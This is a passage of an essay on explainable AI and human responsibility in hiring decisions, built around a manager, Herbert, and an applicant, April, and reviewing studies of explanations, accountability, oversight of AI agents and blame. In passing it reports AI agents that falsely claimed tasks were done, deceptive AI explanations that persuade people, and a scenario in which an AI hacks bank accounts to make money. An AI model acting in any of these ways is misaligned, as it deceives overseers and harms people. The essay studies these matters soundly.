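Most of these experiments measure people's decisions rather than their understanding of the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes this point about earlier work on incorrect explanations. Such explanations can lower people's accuracy, but perhaps only by changing how much they trust the AI. To test understanding, researchers can ask people to predict the model's output in a new case, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did. The short formula helped people make these predictions, but it made them worse at correcting the model's biggest mistake.

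Researchers can also test what people have learned about the task once the AI is taken away. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people identified architectural styles with the help of an AI that explained its advice in words. When incorrect explanations accompanied correct advice, people did worse both with the AI and on their own afterwards. They had apparently learned to look for the wrong things. If Herbert reads in the system's explanation that April ranks low for lack of experience abroad, when the real cause is something else, he may start to hold that lack against other applicants too.

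Sound explanations do not necessarily teach people much either. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) tested explanations in image classification. The explanations considerably improved people's performance while they had the AI's help, but did not notably improve their lasting knowledge. They also made people more likely to follow the AI's answers, even when those were wrong.

Explanations in fluent prose may be especially persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* reports, according to its abstract on beSpacific, that AI-written explanations can make people believe false classifications, and that neither a reflective style of thinking nor a person's level of trust in AI necessarily protects them. People found the explanations less credible when the stated reason did not support the conclusion, but this does not protect them when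 the reasoning is sound and the premise is false. If a language model writes that April is likely to leave because she has changed jobs four times in five years, Herbert will find nothing wrong with the reasoning, and he has to look at her CV to check whether the premise is true.

### When hiding the grounds makes advice more persuasive

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, use a mathematical model to ask when a person will change her mind on an AI's advice. She has to judge whether something is the case, and two features might tell her. One of them reveals the answer and the other is noise, but she is not certain which is which. She can go wrong by overlooking a feature or by relying on the wrong one, and so can the AI. If they disagree, there are two possible sources:

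- **Attention difference:** the AI has noticed something that she missed in the feature she considers decisive.
- **Comprehension difference:** the AI has found nothing there, and disagrees because it considers the other feature decisive.

In the model, learning of an attention difference always persuades her, because it shows that she overlooked something. A comprehension difference persuades her only if she has a low enough opinion of her own judgment. If she cannot see the AI's reasons, she has to estimate which kind of difference caused the disagreement.

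Suppose Herbert wants to hire April, but the system predicts that she will leave within a year. The prediction may be based on a series of short jobs listed on the second page of her CV, which he skipped. If he knew about them, he would put the probability that she will leave at 0.8. Or it may be based on her excellent grades and languages, which he has already considered, and he would put the probability at only 0.4. If he sees the system's reasons, he will reject her in the first case and hire her in the second.

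Now suppose he sees only the warning and considers both cases equally likely. The probability that she will leave is then

$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4=0.6$$

and he rejects her whichever case is true. The possibility that he missed something makes him accept a judgment that he would have refused if he had seen it. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect.

The result depends on how likely Herbert thinks it is that he missed something. With these numbers, he follows the warning if he puts that chance at a quarter or more. A manager who knows he skims applications is therefore easy to persuade. A careful manager who puts the chance at a tenth arrives at 0.44 and ignores the warning, even when he did miss something.

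Persuading Herbert more often does not make him more accurate. If he saw the grounds, he would be right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, or 70% on average. Without them, he follows every warning and is right 60% of the time. Li and colleagues accept that hiding the grounds normally reduces accuracy in this way for someone who wants only to be right.

This disadvantage can become an advantage when people also care about their reputation. In this part of the model, an evaluator such as Herbert's boss tries to infer how good his judgment is from how he responds to the AI. Some managers judge perfectly which feature matters, while others are worse at this than the AI. If everyone can see that a manager and the AI disagree only about how to weigh the evidence, the best managers will stand by their own view. A weaker manager would reveal that he is not one of them by giving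 way, so he also stands firm and ignores advice that would have improved his decision.

If the reasons for the advice are hidden, even the best managers defer to it, because they may have overlooked something. Weaker managers can then follow it without embarrassment. The best managers lose some accuracy, but Li and colleagues prove that average accuracy rises if the best managers are few enough.

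The proof assumes that managers care only about their reputation. The advantage may disappear if someone later checks the decisions, because a good manager then gains from having stood firm. Letting managers consult the AI in private can also reduce the pressure on them without keeping anything from them. Li and colleagues prove the averaging effect only if it is rare enough for people and AI to see things that are not there. If people and AI made only that kind of mistake and never overlooked anything, hiding the grounds for the advice would make it less persuasive. The effect might therefore disappear with a system that often invents gaps in applicants' CVs.

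In the experiments, explanations often made people agree with the AI more, but in Li and colleagues' model they can make people agree less. These findings are compatible because the model assumes a perfectly rational person who learns exactly what the AI saw and which feature it relied on. The highlights on beer reviews, by contrast, mostly pointed to words that supported the AI's answer, so they gave readers little reason to object.

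Herbert is more willing to follow a warning when its reasons are hidden, but that would not help April. If she asks why he thinks she will leave, he can say only that the system warned him and that he may have missed something. In half of such cases he missed nothing, and rejected her because of an assessment of her grades and languages that he does not share. If he had seen the system's reasons and been persuaded by them, he could have told her about the short jobs, and she could have replied that they were all fixed-term contracts. The career-concern result sharpens this conflict, because the company's decisions improve while its managers become less able to justify them.

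### Designs that do better

Changing when and how people receive advice looks more promising than adding an explanation. One option is to ask people for their own judgment before showing them the advice. In another experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,000 people estimated all the apartment prices before learning that there was a model. When they later revised their estimates, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who did not.

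This removed the harm the formula had done but did not make the formula useful for catching errors. The procedure also differed in other ways from the earlier experiments, in which people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes a broader family of such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, which push people to think analytically about an AI's explanations.

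A second option is to give the explanation without a recommendation, so that people have to draw the conclusion themselves. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), with 221 participants, people who received explanations without recommendations had an average learning score of 0.34, compared with 0.14 for people who got only minimal feedback on their answers. A replication with 270 people confirmed the difference. People who received explanations as feedback learned about as much (0.32), so leaving out the recommendation may matter less than making people do some of the reasoning. Herbert's system could report that applicants with several short jobs tend to leave early, without ranking anyone, and he would have to decide whether this applied to April.

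An explanation can also address the mistake a person is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the answer a person would probably have given. Participants felt more autonomous with these than with explanations of the AI's choice alone. Herbert's explanation might start with the experience that put April in his top three, then give the system's reasons for ranking her lower.

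Prompting people to think does not always improve their decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested showing people the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared six interfaces and found no significant improvement when the AI asked people questions.

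Matschak and colleagues suggest requiring people to record a first judgment and justify any later change to it, though their experiment did not test this. The requirement would give Herbert something to tell April even if it did not change his accuracy. If he has written down why she belongs in his top three and then drops her, he has to state what changed his mind. If only her rank has changed, he will find that out before she asks him why he dropped her.

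## When a decision counts as the human's own

Suppose the company adopts this rule, so that Herbert records his first judgment of each applicant and explains any later change. A judge hearing a complaint from April might read his record to learn what happened to her application, whether anyone broke a rule and who should compensate her. April may also want to know whether Herbert judged her at all or only put his name to the ranking, so a record that is enough for the judge may not be enough for her.

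Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, argue that transparency always has an audience and a purpose. The information must be relevant to that purpose, and the audience must be able to obtain and understand it. It may concern the algorithm itself or the setting in which people use it. In Herbert's case, transparency can have two quite different purposes:

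- **Transparency for accountability** lets a forum find out what happened, question whoever was in charge and impose consequences. It needs records of how people designed, bought, tested and used the system.
- **Transparency for attributability** shows whether the decision expresses the decision-maker's own judgment. It needs evidence of what she considered, what she could have changed and why she agreed.

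Hayes and colleagues do not draw this contrast, and the labels are not standard. The first purpose comes from political scientists who study institutional accountability, and the second from philosophers who follow Watson on attributability. Zeiser's *Owning Decisions* (2024) comes closest to connecting the two purposes, arguing that decision support raises a problem of attributability that debates about blame tend to miss.

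### What a forum needs

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) examines institutional accountability, the relationship between an actor and a forum. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The forum must be able to question the actor as well as judge it. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise it would only be supplying information. These consequences need not be formal penalties. Many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties but can still be very effective in getting people redress.

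On this account, openness alone does not make anyone accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine what the actor discloses. If Herbert's company published the source code of its hiring system, April could read it, but the company would not have to answer her questions about it. An employment tribunal that can question the managers and award compensation is a forum in Bovens's sense. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that principles such as transparency and explainability will have little effect unless someone can call an organisation to account for ignoring them.

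A tribunal can do little if the company has kept no records. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, therefore want organisations to make the whole decision process reviewable, including what people do before and after the model runs. They take the idea from English administrative law, under which courts reviewing a public body's decision mostly ask whether the official followed a proper process, not whether she reached the right result. She may take advice, but she may not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. She must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. She has no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues think this kind of review would also work for private companies, though they do not want to impose these legal standards on them.

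Their framework divides the process into four stages, each with its own records:

- **Commissioning:** why the company wanted the system, what risks it foresaw and what it agreed with the vendor.
- **Model building:** where the data came from, which features the developers chose and how they tested the model.
- **Decision-making:** what went into the system and came out of it, and what the person using it did.
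- **Investigation:** who audited the process, what they found and what the company disclosed.

With these records, a reviewer can often check for irrelevant information without understanding the model. She can look at the features the developers selected, the training data and what the company entered about April. She would learn from these that the model uses postcodes, but she would also need test results for different groups to find out that postcodes stand in for race.

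Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what people actually do, because it often differs from the official procedure. The company's manual may require Herbert to read every file, while the log shows that he opened April's for four seconds. They also warn against recording everything, because a reviewer may be unable to find what matters in a huge archive, and a leak could harm the applicants.

Traceability connects such records to one another. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and who was responsible for them. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Joshua Kroll argues that the records should also show how people came to build the system as they did and for what purpose. One should be able to trace April's score of 31 points not only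 to a certain version of the model but also to, say, the decision to train it on past managers' choices, and to the company's reasons for accepting this.

Companies may struggle to meet even the more modest standard. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software and AI systems. How an AI system behaves depends on its model version, instructions, tools and settings, and people can change any of these separately. A reliable record would contain an identifier computed from all of them, so that any change would produce a different identifier. None of the 47 platforms records one by default. Of the 27 that specialise in AI models and agents, 16 assign version numbers, but these can stop matching the systems they name. Suppose the vendor rewrote the system's instructions in the week April applied. Even with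 excellent test reports, the company might be unable to prove that they describe the system that ranked her.

Azarang also proposes checking whether an authorised person approved a release after the evidence for it was available. By design, the check does not cover whether the approval was considered or a ritual. Most records of Herbert's decisions will have the same limit. His name, the time and his click show that the rejection passed through him, and is therefore traceable to him, but not that it expressed his judgment, which attributability requires.

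### Whose values the decision expresses

Zeiser's example is a recruiter called Susan. She wants a diverse workforce, likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics, and sometimes gives priority to team spirit. If she read all the applications herself, her choice would express these values. But there are too many to read, so she uses a system that ranks them. She has a good general idea of how it works, but does not know how it weighs experience against education or accounts for diversity.

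Zeiser thinks the decision is less Susan's own if she follows the ranking. An attributability gap arises when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence a decision and that the decision-maker has not endorsed. This can happen even if the tool makes no mistake. The tool might weigh everything exactly as Susan would, but if she does not know this, the match is a coincidence and the decision still does not express her agency. Kozlovski similarly describes Herbert as a messenger delivering the system's verdict when he cannot see its reasons.

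One remedy Zeiser discusses is for Susan to learn which values are built into the tool and decide whether she endorses them, though current explanation methods give her only limited help. Another is for her to adjust the tool to match her own values. That would make the decision more fully hers, but if every manager set different weights, April's chances would depend on which manager received her file.

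The remaining option is to use software only for facts and leave the value judgments to people, but factual estimates also depend on value judgments. Even if a system only estimates how likely April is to leave within a year and recommends nothing, somebody has already decided what counts as leaving, which past employees to learn from and which kind of error is worse. If the developers preferred to overestimate the risk, a manager who likes to give people a chance will see more warnings than she would have wanted, without knowing why. Zeiser accepts that people often rely on the value judgments of others, for example when they trust a scientific study. Attributability therefore comes in degrees, and some decisions need less of it than others.

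This account may ask too much of employees. Suppose the company requires every manager to have a degree, and Herbert thinks the rule is silly. If he rejects someone because of it, his decision does not reflect his own view of what makes a good manager. But he knows the rule, has agreed to apply it as part of his job and can tell the applicant what it is. She can then ask the company to defend it. If he relies on a ranking with hidden weights, he cannot knowingly accept the standard or tell her what it is. So a decision seems to count as Herbert's own if he understands the standard and accepts it in his role, even if he would have chosen a different one.

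### Meaningful human control

Engineers and regulators often hope to secure human responsibility through "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics pointed out that a person may be present without being able to influence what a fast and complicated machine does. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control:

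- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for what it does.

"System" here includes the people and institutions around the software. A company cannot satisfy the tracing condition, which is not about records, just by naming somebody as responsible. That person also needs suitable training and a practical way to act on her responsibility. Kozlovski gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, where just naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not have met the condition.

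These conditions can hold without making April's rejection Herbert's own. Suppose the hiring system responds to every good reason for and against each applicant, and the head of human resources understands it well and accepts responsibility for it, while Herbert signs the letters without thinking about them. The responsible person is then the head of human resources rather than Herbert, whose values have made no difference. Zeiser makes the general objection that the framework helps systems conform to shared moral norms and helps identify someone to hold accountable, but is not designed to preserve the individual decision-maker's contribution.

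An undated online essay, *the decision no one authored*, reaches a similar conclusion with different labels. It describes an "attributive gap" when an outcome can't be traced to anyone, and accepts that meaningful human control can close this gap. An "answerability gap" remains, because the person to whom the outcome is traced may never have exercised the judgment for which others want to hold her responsible. In Zeiser's terms, the answerability gap is the one that concerns attributability.

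Kozlovski thinks that giving people access to a system's reasons will often be an effective way to satisfy the tracing condition. But he also quotes Santoni de Sio's later view that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps.

### Four versions of Herbert

Suppose Herbert has a perfect explanation of April's ranking. He knows that she ranks low because she has less experience abroad than her rivals, and he knows how heavily this counted. Whether the decision to reject her is his own still depends on what he does with the explanation and on what the company lets him do.

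Suppose he approves the ranking without reading anything. A log of the time he spent on each file would let a tribunal establish this and ask the company why it allowed it. Even though the model is fully explained, the rejection can't be attributed to him as a judgment about April, because he never formed one. It may express his attitude to his job, and April can hold that against him if he had time to read her file. If the company gave him 400 files a day, the company is largely responsible even for his haste.

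Now suppose Herbert has April in his top three. He reads the explanation and thinks about the Singapore office, where the last two managers resigned. He concludes that experience abroad matters more than he had assumed, and he drops her. This decision is his own even though the software suggested the reason, just as it would be if a colleague had persuaded him.

It is hard to prove that a decision is the human's own. Zeiser treats the ability to justify a decision as a guarantee of this, but people can invent justifications for choices they barely thought about, and a language model could write one for Herbert in seconds. His notes under the company's rule are better evidence, because he wrote the first one before he saw the ranking. His other decisions are also evidence. If he gives weight to experience abroad only when the system does, he is probably deferring to it.

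Herbert could also override the system by rejecting April even though it ranks her first. This would show that he could depart from the ranking and did, but not that he weighed her application. He may have acted on a whim, or because she is Black. In the second case the rejection is thoroughly attributable to him, which makes it worse, so attributability is not a sign that a decision was good.

Even when a manager overrides the system's ranking, the decision may be only partly his own. If the system showed him ten applicants out of 300, he chose among the ten but did not exclude the other 290. Records of overrides can also mislead. A company that asks managers for reasons only when they depart from the ranking will learn nothing about the approvals. It also gives managers a reason to approve, since approving saves them paperwork.

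Finally, suppose Herbert has no power to override the ranking. The software may not let him change it, or the company may discipline anyone who does. He signs April's letter, but the rejection belongs to the people who made the rule. This seems true even if he reads everything and fully agrees. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone can be responsible for an action even if he could not have done otherwise, as long as he acted for his own reasons. In Frankfurt's examples, however, the person's own choice still causes the action. Herbert's agreement is his own, but it doesn't cause the rejection, because the letter would go out whatever he thought.

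The company can be accountable in all four cases, even if nobody can explain the model. If the system is completely opaque and Herbert cannot override it, a tribunal can still examine why the company bought it, what the vendor promised and whether anyone compared its results for Black and white applicants. It can also question the directors and order the company to compensate April. Lechterman reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that people can be accountable for something without being responsible for it, for instance when a subordinate, a pet or a machine caused it. The tribunal might never find out why April ranked low, but it could refuse to accept the company's ignorance as an excuse.

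The reverse can also happen. A manager at a small firm may weigh April's application carefully, keep no notes and answer to nobody. The decision to reject her is then entirely his own, but no forum can find out how he reached it.

### Hiding behind a person, or behind a machine

A company may find it convenient to give Herbert the final signature but no real power. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in his position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and long reliance on automation had left the pilots poorly prepared to handle the situation.

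Traceability can make this worse. If the only record of April's rejection is Herbert's approval, an investigator will trace the decision to him and may look no further. A fuller record would include how many files he had to process each day, whether he could change the ranking, and what happened to managers who changed it. The company may not want to collect this evidence. Herbert needs it as much as April does, because it may be all that distinguishes him from a manager who had every opportunity to examine the files and chose not to.

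An organisation can also use technology to escape blame. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this agency laundering. Someone launders her agency when she uses a technology or process to do something, thereby obscures her own moral responsibility, and so keeps others from demanding an account of the bad results. Their examples include Facebook's automated suggestions for advertisers and the algorithms that American school districts use to evaluate teachers. Relying on an algorithm does not by itself count as agency laundering. Herbert's company would not be laundering its agency if it announced that it had chosen the ranking system and would answer for the results.

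A moral crumple zone is a place where blame lands, and it can develop without anybody intending it, whereas agency laundering is something an actor does. The two can combine when a company uses both a system and a nominal decision-maker. When April asks about the ranking, the company replies that it was only advice and that Herbert decided. When she asks Herbert, he replies that the system put her near the bottom. Both answers are true but incomplete, and together they leave her with nobody who will defend the decision. If Herbert could have read her file, he is also laundering some of his own agency.

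Explanations can contribute to this. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that developers could use explanations to make scapegoats of the people affected. If the company tells April which qualifications would have improved her score, the result may seem to have been under her control, and therefore partly her fault.

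One test for both problems is to ask what would have happened if the person had disagreed. If Herbert could have stopped the rejection and had the time and information to consider it, the company is entitled to send April to him first. If not, the company itself should answer for the decision.

### When the human sets the aims in advance

In all four versions of Herbert's case, he receives a recommendation and then responds to it. With an AI agent, there may be no recommendation to respond to. Suppose the company gives Herbert an agent that advertises the post, searches for candidates, reads applications, arranges interviews and sends rejections. April then receives a rejection letter that no human has seen. There would be little point in having the agent if Herbert had to approve every step, but if he only reviewed the overall results each month, he would find problems after they had affected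 people.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that people exercise much of their control before the agent acts. Herbert would write what they call a normative agenda, which contains four kinds of instruction:

- what the agent should achieve, and which aims take priority;
- what it may and may not do to achieve them;
- which values, commitments and institutional norms it should consider when the rules do not settle a case;
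- when it must stop and hand the matter to a person.

The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, Herbert inspects what it did, revises the agenda and lets it continue.

The paper's main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings on her behalf, and each refusal makes sense, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares about supervising her students and would reject this pattern, even though she might have approved each refusal. Similarly, a hiring agent that favours candidates who can attend an interview this week could gradually exclude people who cannot easily take time off from their jobs.

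Baum and colleagues connect this with the tracking condition. An agent can respond well to the reasons relevant to a single step without following the plans and values behind the whole task. People therefore have to state those plans and values in advance, in a form the agent can follow and they can check later.

Baum and colleagues hold that Kiener's account of answerability without fault also covers the person who sets the agenda. Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. Herbert may have had no chance to notice the problem when the agent rejected April, but he had an earlier chance to take precautions against unfair rejections, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against such rejections.

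That is a good reason to let April question Herbert about his agenda. He might justify it, or admit that it was defective but show that he could not reasonably have known. But her rejection may still not express his judgment. If he told the agent to put experience abroad above good grades, and it rejected her for that reason, the standard is his even though he never heard of her. However, Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can write a complete agenda. Where his does not cover a case, the agent has to choose between considerations, and the result may reflect Herbert's values no more than the hidden weights reflect Susan's.

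Inspection can change this. If Herbert discovers that the agent penalises people with inflexible jobs and leaves the agenda as it is, he has accepted that standard, and later rejections under it are attributable to him. The inspection comes too late for April unless he also reopens her application. He also needs reliable evidence of what the agent did. Baum and colleagues cite a test of deployed agents in which some reported completing a task when they had not. Explanations would not help either if there were too many for anyone to read.

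The paper also assigns different failures to different parties. If Herbert wrote a careless agenda or never inspected the results, he is at fault. If the software could not represent his agenda, or the agent did not follow it, the provider must answer. Sometimes both must answer for the same harm, and then each is fully answerable rather than bearing only a share. This would prevent Herbert and the provider from avoiding responsibility by blaming each other, at least if some forum can make them respond.

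The scheme is harder to apply to a company than to a researcher with a digital secretary, because its account of responsibility assumes that one person sets the agenda. Baum and colleagues leave cases where several people or an institution set it for later work. In hiring, lawyers, executives and the vendor may each have written part of the agenda before Herbert sees it. He could then become a crumple zone, taking the blame for an agenda that is his in name only. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspections can turn into "oversight theatre". They also hold that people who cannot oversee agents properly should postpone using them for high-risk purposes.

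Herbert could instruct the agent to refer every rejection to him. He might read each file and make the decision his own if there were a dozen applicants, but with several thousand he would soon be approving the rejections without reading the files.

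## Whom people hold responsible when a system explains itself

People may blame somebody other than Herbert for a rejection, whether or not the decision was his own. If April hears that the system ranked her low for lack of experience abroad, she might blame Herbert, his employer, the vendor, the software or herself, and she could be wrong about any of them. An explanation may change whom people blame without changing who deserves blame. Philosophers mostly ask whom it is right to hold responsible (warranted responsibility), while psychologists can measure whom people in fact hold responsible (perceived responsibility).

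### How an explanation could misdirect blame

Advocates of XAI hope that explanations will help people trace responsibility back to humans. Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that post hoc explanations could make this harder when a system makes decisions itself or comes close to it.

Lima and colleagues first argue that explanations may lead people to blame the system itself. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes blame as a response to the reasons on which someone acted. A person who reads that the system rejected April "because she lacks experience abroad" may take this to be the system's own reason, and blame the system if the reason is a bad one. Lima and colleagues also describe two psychological effects that could lead people to blame the system. People blame an agent more if they think it acted intentionally, and stating reasons makes an action look intentional. People also blame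 agents who seem capable of preventing a harm, and a system that explains itself may seem more capable than it is.

Evidence supported the general claims about intention and capacity, though much of it came from studies of how people judge other people. Experiments had also shown that people blame AI systems for harm. But the link between these findings, that explaining a decision makes people blame the system more, was still a conjecture.

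Advocates of counterfactual explanations recommend them partly because they give people like April more control. Lima and colleagues argue that this can also make a rejection look partly like her own fault, an impression they think is usually mistaken. For example, a loan applicant who learns that she has too little collateral cannot do much about it. They also cite research in which even people with a background in AI misused explanations. This research supports the claim that April's control is partly an illusion, but it is not evidence that anyone blames her.

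Developers could gain either way, because they choose what the explanation contains. They could emphasise the system's part in the decision, or the applicant's, and leave out their own. This part of the argument depends on developers having the motive and opportunity to do this, and on both conjectures about blame being true.

An earlier study by three of the same authors gives some support to the idea that people treat an AI system as owing them reasons. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) showed about 400 people short descriptions of bail cases, based on real defendants in Florida. Each participant saw eight cases, half with an AI program and half with a human judge. The program or judge advised another judge in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants rated their agreement with statements about various kinds of responsibility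 on a scale from −3 to 3.

Participants agreed most with the statement that an adviser or decision-maker, whether human or AI, should justify its advice or decision. They expected this slightly less of AI advisers than of human ones (a difference of 0.17), but their expectations of AI and human decision-makers did not differ significantly. They blamed AI and humans to a similar, low degree, but gave humans more authority and more of the obligation to protect defendants' rights or prevent further crimes.

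Someone who agrees that an AI judge should justify its decisions may only mean that the court should supply an explanation, so this result does not show that people see the program as an agent. The study also gave nobody an explanation. In the advice experiment, the judge always followed the advice, but participants rated only the adviser and not the judge, who was in Herbert's position.

### Blame when the explanation varies

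To test the conjecture, researchers have to change the explanation and nothing else. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, did this in three experiments with 1,153 people. In the first, 209 people read about a company whose AI system had rejected Taylor's application for a software developer job. Some read no explanation, some read that the system had rejected her because she lacked the necessary experience, and some read that it had rejected her because she was a woman. They then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved.

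The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much people blamed the system, the developer or the company. The sexist explanation made them blame the developer and the company more, but not the system. The version people read accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame of the developer and 8% in blame of the company.

The other two experiments were set in a hospital, where an AI system classified a patient with worrying symptoms as non-critical. She either received medication after a long wait or died. No real system would be designed to give explanations that showed it was breaking the law, so the third experiment included explanations that cited race in kidney disease, where doctors may lawfully consider it. When the researchers pooled all three experiments, an ordinary explanation again had no effect on blame of the system, the developer or the organisation using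 it. A discriminatory explanation mostly increased blame of the developer, while the patient's death mostly increased blame of the hospital.

The best predictor of how much people blamed the system was whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Some wrote that software cannot be at fault and gave it almost no blame. Others pointed to the machine's role in the decision and blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. In these experiments, this second group also blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did, by about a third of a point.

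These results count against the first part of the 2022 argument. With so many participants, a large effect of explanations would probably have shown up, though a small one could have gone unnoticed. One earlier experiment that the 2023 paper cites did find an effect on a different target, the users, whom people blamed less when machines explained their mistakes. The 2023 experiments also leave two gaps that matter for April's case. The AI made the decision alone, so participants could blame a company but not a person in Herbert's position. Participants also didn't rate Taylor's own responsibility or read a counterfactual about what she should change. The conjecture that explanations shift blame to the affected person therefore remains untested.

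The findings also suggest that blame depends on what an explanation mentions, whether or not the explanation is faithful. Suppose April's race lowered her score. If the company tells her so, people will probably blame the company and the vendor more than if it had told her nothing. If it gives her a true counterfactual that mentions only her years of experience, they will probably blame both no more than if it had told her nothing. Lima and colleagues recognise this danger, and take some comfort from their finding that merely adding an explanation did not reduce blame. But a developer who wants to avoid blame for discrimination only needs to offer an explanation that leaves the discrimination out.

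Some kinds of explanation seem to reduce how much people blame a machine. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people about robots that had to violate one norm to respect another. A justification, which explains why the robot acted and also states the norm or value the action upheld, reduced moral disapproval more than an explanation alone. This held even for people who disagreed with what the robot had done.

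On this evidence, April might object less to "we need someone who can support the Singapore team from the first day" than to "insufficient experience abroad". A language model could write the longer explanation whether or not anyone at the company had that concern. The experiments measured disapproval of the robot, so they do not show whether people would also judge its maker less harshly.

Lima and colleagues recommended in 2022 that explanations avoid presenting the system as an agent, and suggested that the law might even require a system to declare that it has no intentions. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* gives some reason to think such wording affects people's judgments. In the first version of the study, people rated a human as more responsible, and as acting more intentionally, when the consequences were bad. After the researchers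 removed words for mental states from the stories and clarified the question about responsibility, people attributed more intention to both humans and robots when the consequences were good. Because the researchers made both changes together, it is unclear how much the mental-state words contributed.

People may assign responsibility based more on what a system does than on how it describes itself. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI system to make money, and it did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the system more than the user, although it had given no explanation. When they gave their reasons, 20% mentioned the system's autonomy and 6% mentioned its capability.

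### When the machine cannot take the blame

A court cannot order software to pay compensation, so a jury that blames the software has to assign that fault to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as the loss of a business's data. Each juror divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

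Of the 190 jurors who passed the checks in both their cases, 36% had given the AI some of the fault at least once. Three jurors who started from identical figures show what could happen next:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division (all three) | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second division, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
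| Second division, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved all of the AI's fault to the company that deployed it. Juror B kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions as before. Juror C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's.

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to describe cases where the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user. How common it is depends on the standard used. If the deployer ought to take on all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee's negligence, there was leakage in 71 of 97 cases (73%). If the others may share the AI's fault in proportion to their existing shares, as juror B had them do, there was leakage in only 26 of 95 cases (27%), and in 13 of those the victim's share rose more than proportionally. Some of these changes may have little to do with the AI, because people often give different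 numbers when asked the same thing twice, and the study had no comparison group that divided the fault again with the AI still included.

This need not conflict with the finding that people who blame the machine do not blame its developer less. The 2023 experiments used a separate scale for each party, so participants could blame everyone heavily, whereas jurors have to assign percentages that add up to 100. A juror can therefore think the deployer fully to blame and still assign it a smaller share when there are more parties to consider.

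The study also bears on the idea that people blame a system because it seems to have a mind. Jurors assigned the AI only slightly more fault if they thought that the AI systems they use every day could plan or feel (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The study did not vary whether the AI explained itself, so it cannot show whether an explanation would shift more fault to the victim. It does show how that could happen if explanations increase blame of the system.

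Courts use these shares to decide how much money the victim can recover. Suppose her loss is 100,000 dollars. In a state that deducts the victim's share and makes each defendant pay only its own, she is entitled to 90,000 dollars under juror A's figures and 75,000 under juror C's. If the user has no money, the victim collects 55,000 dollars from the company under juror A's figures and 30,000 under juror C's. In a state that bars recovery by any victim who is even slightly at fault, she receives nothing under either juror's figures.

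None of this makes juror C right, but jurors' opinions about responsibility matter to the law here because they decide what a victim receives. Lawmakers can limit the resulting harm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a victim should be able to recover everything she is owed from any defendant who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. Under juror C's figures, she could then collect the full 75,000 dollars from the company.

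April's complaint would be about discrimination rather than an accident. For such cases, Nguyen and colleagues point to a 2026 Colorado law. If an automated system materially influenced the decision, its developers and deployers are held responsible in proportion to their relative fault. How people divide blame between the vendor and Herbert's employer could therefore affect who pays her.

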